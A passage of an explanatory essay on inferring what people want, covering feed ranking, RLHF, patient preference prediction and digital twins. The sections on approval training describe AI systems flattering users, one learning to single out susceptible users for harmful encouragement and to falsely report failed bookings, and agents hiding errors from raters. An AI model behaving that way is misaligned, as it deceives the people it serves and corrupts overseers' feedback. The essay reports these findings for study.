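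A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. It did this by adding a standard users had not asked for. The tilt towards people's own side may also be smaller on a real platform, which could search far more than twenty tweets for civil ones from opponents. The study covers a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.

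### How approval rewards flattery

Developers train chatbots on ratings more than on clicks. If the raters in RLHF favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will score such answers higher. The chatbot will then learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

People tend to rate such answers highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering model, and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs and choices. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would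 have rated a different answer.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Feeling understood is a reasonable thing to want, so their approval is harder to dismiss as a mistake. But in a three-week study, people who used sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions, a change that a rating given straight after a conversation can't reflect.

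Approval rises with flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's trust rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. The objective version was also more likely to reduce users' confidence, as good advice sometimes should. Training on approval may therefore produce a chatbot that pleases people with flattery they don't notice.

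### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

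OpenAI also relied too much on approval when it tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted on Willison's blog, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

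This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the ratings from those of the other changes. OpenAI also suspects that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also points out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't suit them all. Letting people choose a personality would help with differences in taste, but it might not reduce flattery, since many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic style.

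### Learning whom to manipulate

User ratings appeal to developers because they are free, serve commercial goals and let a chatbot adapt to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot trains repeatedly on such ratings. They started with a version of Meta's Llama that had already gone through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings.

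Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to do harmful things that earned approval. In one setting, it encouraged users who wanted support for habits such as drug use. In another, its tool for booking travel failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the chatbot told them the booking had gone through.

Most people would not approve of encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about them, and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, presumably because the tests contained few cues that a user was susceptible.

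Two remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the travel setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot started talking users out of their trips to avoid reporting a failed booking.

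The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find such users if they exist, as the theory of influenceable preferences would predict. It does not show how many exist. Using paid raters carries less of this risk, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

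### Why harder optimisation makes it worse

A reward model can be right about most answers and still lead to bad ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = *m* × true quality + (1 − *m*) × spurious feature,

where the spurious feature is anything that raters reward but that doesn't make an answer better, such as flattery. RLHF makes each answer more or less likely according to its learned reward:

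new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*k* × learned reward).

The number *k* measures how hard the developer optimises, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is smaller.

In Gans's example, *m* is 0.6 and the model can give three answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
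| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward looks sound at first. It correctly ranks the two common answers, and its only error is to put a rare answer slightly ahead of the good one. Applying the formula with larger and larger values of *k* gives these results:

| *k* | Share of flattering answers | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
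|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

Mild optimisation helps because it replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, further optimisation can raise the learned reward only by replacing good answers with flattering ones, and quality eventually approaches 0.4. A developer who could see the last column would stop early, but developers see only the learned reward, which keeps rising. Gans recommends optimising less aggressively when a reward may be wrong. He also proves that if the learned reward equals true quality, optimising it never makes the average answer worse.

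Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when agreement with users' false beliefs will increase. For a given prompt, it increases exactly when

average of exp(*k* × reward) over agreeing answers > average of exp(*k* × reward) over correcting answers.

When *k* is small, this means agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers. When *k* is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if correcting answers score better on average. The change is small if the original model nearly always corrects the user, because it gives few agreeing answers to make more common.

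Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards to bias in raters' comparisons, and they found in experiments that such differences are common. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. Developers who apply this penalty need a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief, which is easier when the prompt is about arithmetic than when it is about a quarrel between friends.

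### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour without being biased or flattered. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches an agent when raters judge only what they can see.

Suppose an agent has to install some software, and a rater reads its log. Success is worth 10, skipping the job is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. The agent can also hide error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. If half of all attempts fail, an attempt is worth 2.5 on average if the agent leaves errors visible and 2 if it hides them.

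An empty log can mean that the agent hid a failure or that it skipped the job. If the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is *h*, she scores an empty log at −6*h*. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 5 − 3*h*, which is more than 2.5 when *h* is below 5/6. A rater who puts *h* at 4/5 will therefore still teach the agent to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters who are too suspicious can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that an agent must show at least one of these faults if it learns a policy that looks best to the rater while the truly best policy looks worse. The proof assumes that the same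 events always look the same to the rater.

One remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the model of the rater's behaviour. This produced the best policy in three of four simple simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method can't help when two outcomes look identical to the rater. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater would mind the difference.

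### In defence of watching what people do

Platforms have practical reasons to rely on behaviour. Every visit produces clicks, but platforms rarely observe stated preferences, as Milli and colleagues note. People get tired of surveys, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue even after asking about only twenty tweets. Surveys are also slow, and a new video may need ranking within minutes, long before enough people have answered questions about it.

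People's statements can also be wrong. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they hadn't made, and two-hour interviews did not help digital twins predict how people would behave with real money. Someone who says in a survey that she wants more documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be, and may enjoy quiz shows more.

The worst failures with chatbots came from ratings, which are statements, so those failures don't show that statements are a better guide than behaviour to what people want. People rate a flattering answer, or click on an angry tweet, before they know the consequences. Ratings are more reliable when the person can see at once whether something worked. OpenAI still considers its users' ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

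### Comparing the signals

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether time spent reflects what its users value. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. This would distinguish the two feeds in the earlier example, where the user viewed ten items on each but had wanted to see only five on one of them. The platform could also count how many people come back, since longer sessions with fewer returning users suggest that people are staying against their better judgement. Or it could insert a pause. If many people leave as soon as they get a moment to decide, impulse was probably keeping them there.

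A company could compare signals directly by randomly assigning people to systems trained on clicks, on immediate ratings or on ratings collected a month later. It would need to judge the systems by a measure that none of them was trained on. If the purpose is to forecast traffic, that measure is what people click next, and the system trained on clicks will probably do best. For factual questions, researchers can check whether the answers are correct. For software work, they can pay a few raters to inspect everything the agent did and see how often ordinary users' ratings agree with theirs.

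Personal advice and entertainment are harder to judge because no independent standard exists. Researchers could let people try each system, have them spend a few weeks without any of them, and then ask which one they want for the next month. If most people chose the system trained on immediate ratings, those ratings would be good enough for most purposes. If most chose the one trained on delayed ratings, companies would have a reason to pay for slower feedback. Using a persuasive chatbot might change what people want, so researchers should also ask them before the trial what they hope to get from the chatbot.

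## The ethics of inferring and imitating what people want

A company that knew exactly which chatbot its users wanted would still have to decide whether to give it to them. Some people want things that would harm them or someone else, and some want very little because they have never had the chance to have more. Working out what people want can also expose facts they would rather keep private.

### Six things an assistant could follow

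*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets for an AI system that serves someone. These often coincide, but suppose the woman from the doughnut shop messages her assistant at noon: "Get me the quickest lunch you can."

| Target | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions (what she tells it to do) | Buy crisps from the machine downstairs |
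| Expressed intentions (what she means) | Find a proper lunch that won't take long |
| Revealed preferences (what her behaviour implies) | Buy a doughnut, as she does on most days |
| Informed preferences (what she would want if rational and informed) | Buy a salad, if temptation or misjudgement explains the doughnuts |
| Interests (what is good for her) | Buy whatever is best for her health, even if she would never choose it |
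| Values (what it morally ought to do) | Get her lunch, but leave the last salad for the colleague who reserved it |

Gabriel finds faults in the first five. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences include bad choices, and they provide little evidence about what people want in emergencies, which are rare. A fully informed person who reasons well may still want to hurt somebody. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being right.

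Gabriel therefore favours values, in the form of principles that combine the other targets. One such principle, from John Stuart Mill, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Gabriel thinks people who disagree need a fair way to choose the principles, and that they can choose them without first identifying the one true moral theory.

### Uninformed and addictive wants

The economist John Harsanyi defended a well-known version of the informed-preference view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. But he distinguished between manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are his name for informed ones, and only these count in his theory. If the woman wrongly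 expects a doughnut to keep her full until evening, an assistant that followed Harsanyi would order the salad. He would not regard this as imposing an outside standard, because the correction appeals to her own wants.

Addiction is harder, because an addict may already know all the facts. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people also have preferences about their own preferences. Some addicts want the drug but wish they didn't, and that wish gives an assistant a reason to help them quit. To justify helping an addict quit when he is content to want the drug, the assistant would have to appeal to his interests instead.

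### Wants shaped by deprivation

Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Suppose a cleaner whose employer has passed her over for promotion for twenty years tells a careers assistant that she only wants steadier shifts. The assistant may help to keep her where she is if it finds them, but if it ignores her request and applies for a supervisor's job on her behalf, it treats her as someone who doesn't know what she wants.

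Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Some think the people who have them lack autonomy, and others think the preferences are bad for those people. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that the first view makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She thinks the second can leave room for cultural differences about what a good life is.

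In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Martha Nussbaum partly answers the charge of paternalism by aiming at what people are able to do and letting them choose whether to do it. On this approach, the assistant would tell the cleaner about the supervisor's job and any training she could get, then look for steadier shifts if she still wanted them. Nussbaum admits that her idea of choice is itself a moral ideal, which stresses critical reasoning more than many people do in their lives.

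Even when a person's wants are not distorted, their choices show only how they rank the options available to them. If nobody has ever offered the cleaner a promotion, her record can't show that she would turn one down.

### Malicious wants

Harsanyi excluded some true preferences too, namely "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In his view, our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He thought the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but that his spiteful preferences shouldn't be counted. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. He thought that even a sadist's pleasure has some value, and that sadism is bad because of the harm it does.

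To apply Harsanyi's rule, a designer has to recognise envy in what people do. In the ultimatum game, a player who gives full weight to being behind rejects an offer of $20 out of $100. An assistant that ignored her envy would accept the offer for her, leaving her $20 richer. But she may have rejected the offer because she objects to unfair treatment, which isn't on Harsanyi's list. She would reject it for either reason, so the designer needs another normative assumption. Harsanyi himself wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

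### The charge of paternalism

Every correction to what people appear to want gives somebody the power to overrule them. Harsanyi's reply, that the correction appeals to the person's own true preferences, is reassuring only if the assistant can find out what those are. A company might be quick to conclude that people truly want what it sells.

Harsanyi also thought that people value free choice for its own sake. He gave that freedom a value *V*, so that an option with the lower value *W*₂ is still permissible when a better one is worth *W*₁, as long as

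*W*₂ + *V* ≥ *W*₁.

He used this to explain why it is morally permissible to read a novel when one could be helping the poor, but we can also apply it to lunch. If temptation explains the woman's choices, the salad is worth 1.9 and the doughnut 1.2, so her assistant should let her have the doughnut whenever *V* is at least 0.7. With a dangerous drug, the gap would be far larger and the case for interfering stronger. The formula doesn't specify *V*, and people who agree about everything else may disagree about how large it is.

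Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend a form of correction in which AI systems pursue competence, meaning success at solving the user's actual problem, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They recognise that a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. For example, it might exaggerate the benefits of a treatment because overconfident patients are more likely to keep taking it. They therefore rule out deception even when it would have good results, and leave the system free only to choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does. This prevents the worst kind of paternalism, because people keep the facts they need to disagree, but an honest assistant could still strongly influence their choices through emphasis alone.

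### Combining many people's wants

Building a system that serves many people raises further disputes. Adding up their preferences requires a common scale, and their choices don't provide one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, among other things, that people who know a system adds up their answers have a reason to exaggerate. An average can also hide the preferences of minorities. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a 2024 study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'. Li supports involving such groups, but notes that this puts the work on them and may favour communities that are already well organised.

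### Whether to copy prejudice

An agent built to act like people has a different task. The café owner's simulated customers should be as greedy and forgetful as the real ones, but it is less obvious that a simulation should be as prejudiced as real people.

In research, there is a good case that simulated people should reproduce real people's prejudices. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more replies than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Suppose a city wants to know whether removing names from job applications would reduce this discrimination, and tests the idea on simulated employers first. If the designer has made those employers ignore race, removing the names will change nothing, and the city may drop a policy that would have worked.

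However, the prejudice has to be of the right kind and amount. The digital twins in the Columbia studies leaned towards stereotypes, and the synthetic samples that Pew tested exaggerated differences between groups. A simulation with these faults could give a group opinions that few of its members hold, so researchers need to check it against real people.

If a company uses the same simulated employers to choose among real applicants, someone loses a job each time the simulation reproduces the prejudice. Copying real employers accurately does not excuse that harm. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

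Some uses fall in between, such as when an employer might use an accurate simulation to predict that customers prefer one kind of staff, and then hire to suit them. The simulation makes no decision, but the employer's decision serves the customers' prejudice. An American appeals court rejected this kind of justification in 1971, when the airline Pan Am argued that it should hire only women as flight attendants because passengers preferred them.

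If a decision-making agent shouldn't copy people's faults, its designer needs a source of standards other than their behaviour. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, recommend explicit rules. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them. They also point out that many biases in behavioural data don't shrink as the data grow. For instance, if people who volunteer their opinions differ from those who don't, recruiting more volunteers won't remove the bias. Kazeev and Phan add that a system adapted to a place where bribery is normal would learn to help people pay bribes.

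The people who write rules may be prejudiced too, but others can read a rule and object to it before it does any damage. This is harder with a pattern that a model has learned from millions of choices.

### Facts that people never disclosed

A program that infers what someone wants may also infer things the person has told nobody. If it learns that a customer strongly avoids pork and alcohol, it has probably learned something about his religion.

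The European Union's data protection law gives extra protection to facts about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among others. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact deserve the same protection as the fact itself. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, including the name of any partner, for publication online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else.

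A company that infers such facts therefore needs explicit consent or one of the law's other exceptions. Consent is difficult because neither the customer nor the company may know in advance what a model will infer. A digital twin makes this worse, since anyone who has it can ask it questions the real person refused to answer. The 2022 ruling doesn't settle how the law treats a model that could reveal a sensitive fact when nobody has yet asked it to.

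### Influence

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when these techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

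The ban requires significant harm, so it would probably cover a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to take drugs but is less likely to cover an assistant that gradually gives someone tastes that are cheaper to satisfy. A regulator who looked only at customer satisfaction would miss this influence because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, satisfied preferences don't show whether the system shaped them.

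### Making a copy of someone

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions under which making and using a digital duplicate of a real person is permissible:

- The person gives informed consent to its creation and to its continuing use.
- It does at least some good.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Its makers take appropriate steps to reduce harms and risks.
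- The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

If the café owner built a twin of each regular customer from loyalty-card records without asking them, the twins would not meet the first condition, even if they were only used to decide who gets a voucher. Simulating customers who don't match any real person would avoid this problem. Whether a twin is acceptable also depends on its use. A widow might agree to have a twin answer a consumer survey for her, but it shouldn't attend her husband's funeral in her place.

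Consent to continuing use means that the person can change her mind. Someone who has lost the capacity to make decisions can't do that, but a prediction of what she wants might be most useful then.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a close relative to decide. In much of the world, the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

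Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives. The patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their representatives predicted these answers correctly about 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

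*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Findings differ on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, but two studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found higher accuracy among relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes or listened to the patient talk about them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further, stating that relatives do no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% accuracy figure, since guessing yes or no at random would be right half the time. But relatives may do no better than a simple rule. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one that predicts a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the situations where they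 could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler for estimating what a particular patient would probably have wanted. Large surveys would link people's treatment preferences to their age, religion, education, experiences and attitudes, and a statistical model could then make the estimate. In 2024 Brian Earp and others, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version. They would train a language model on material such as the patient's own messages and earlier treatment decisions, to create a "digital psychological twin". They defend this proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

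### What the trials found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working predictor of the kind Rid and Wendler had in mind. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, one used information that health records usually contain, and one used more information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. Earp and colleagues note the irony that two of the developers had earlier doubted whether the personalised version could overcome its technical problems.

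Predicting what people want better than their partners do is not impressive if always giving the most common answer would also do better than the partners. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A program that answered "no" for everyone would be right about 75% of them without using any information about them as individuals.

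Results with language models are mixed. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between pairs of treatments with about 70% accuracy. In a test that varied the number of examples of a patient's choices, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report on the same project, describes the patients as synthetic, with answers derived from real people's choices about cancer care.

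*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied moral choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted choices correctly 82% of the time when people had to choose a patient, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

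The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between people and their AI agents, comes from the smallest study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained AI agents to speak for them and then considered five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about resuscitation. Some participants wanted help thinking about their wishes, some wanted evidence to defend those wishes in a dispute, and some would let the agent decide as long as a human signed off. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project, which cites this result, now describes its prototype as a "co-pilot" that helps people apply their own priorities to medical decisions.

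All these tests used people who could still answer for themselves, or data derived from their answers. Earp and colleagues explain that no test can fully avoid this, because an incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction and one who recovers may have changed. According to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that a few general preferences may be of little use in intensive care after a brain injury, where the decision depends on the setting, the timing and the people involved.

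### The objection from autonomy

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argue that even an accurate prediction can fail to respect the patient. If a program predicts that a man would refuse antibiotics, and bases this on what most educated men of his age would do, his own reasons play no part in the decision. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version to answer this objection.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against training a model on a patient's messages and records to predict what he would want. If the messages and records show what he would want, his family should read them directly, because training a model on them loses whom he was talking to, when he said it and whether he was joking. If they don't show what he would want, the model relies on patterns in other people's data and presents the result in his voice. Marchegiani instead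 proposes a search tool that would find the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and show them word for word, with dates and sources, so that relatives and doctors could judge them.

The second half of this argument is more convincing. A guess written in a dying man's voice could easily mislead a family under strain. The first half overlooks evidence that is relevant but indirect. Thirty years of remarks about independence, hospitals and being a burden may not settle any particular question, but a good model might weigh them together better than a relative could. Researchers have not yet shown that any model does. Marchegiani's tool leaves the final interpretation to relatives, who are wrong roughly a third of the time without it.

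Patients may care more about who chooses their treatment than about which treatment they get, a possibility Shalowitz and colleagues raise. A woman who wants her husband to choose for her, even if he might choose wrongly, would not want a hospital to replace him with a more accurate program. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could record in advance whether they want a prediction or a relative to guide their treatment. Earp and colleagues also welcome a proposal to use the predictor to draft such instructions while the person can still correct them. Patients could then say whether the prediction is right, but this wouldn't help those who never write anything down.

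### Whether the agent could be wronged

The simulated people in these studies can also express wants. In *AI Wellbeing*, first circulated in 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have interests of their own. On one leading theory of well-being, a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated. On several leading theories of the mind, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Some agents built on language models keep goals and plans in memory and act on them. For example, one agent in a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 planned a Valentine's Day party and invited the others.

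Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude there is a significant possibility that such agents have desires, and that frustrating those desires is bad for the agents even if they have no conscious experience. If they are right, someone who simulates a job market with a thousand applicants who want each post may be doing a small wrong to every applicant who is rejected.

Sceptics reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing. They can also question whether the desires are real. A model trained to copy people will write what disappointed applicants write, whether or not it wants anything, just as an actor can play Hamlet without wanting revenge. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to machines as well as people, so the agent's behaviour fits both the theory that it wants the party and the theory that it wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can point to the plan in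 the agent's memory, which guides what it does over several days. That makes their case stronger for agents with lasting goals than for a digital twin that answers one survey question and stops. But the plan doesn't answer sceptics who think well-being requires feeling.

A cautious designer could avoid giving an agent wants that its task doesn't need. An assistant can learn to make someone coffee without wanting coffee, and the café owner can forecast sales without giving simulated customers any life outside the café. This caution has a drawback if we want machines to care about us. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that a system can care about people's preferences for their own sake only if it has preferences about preferences, and that the same capacity would make it capable of spite.
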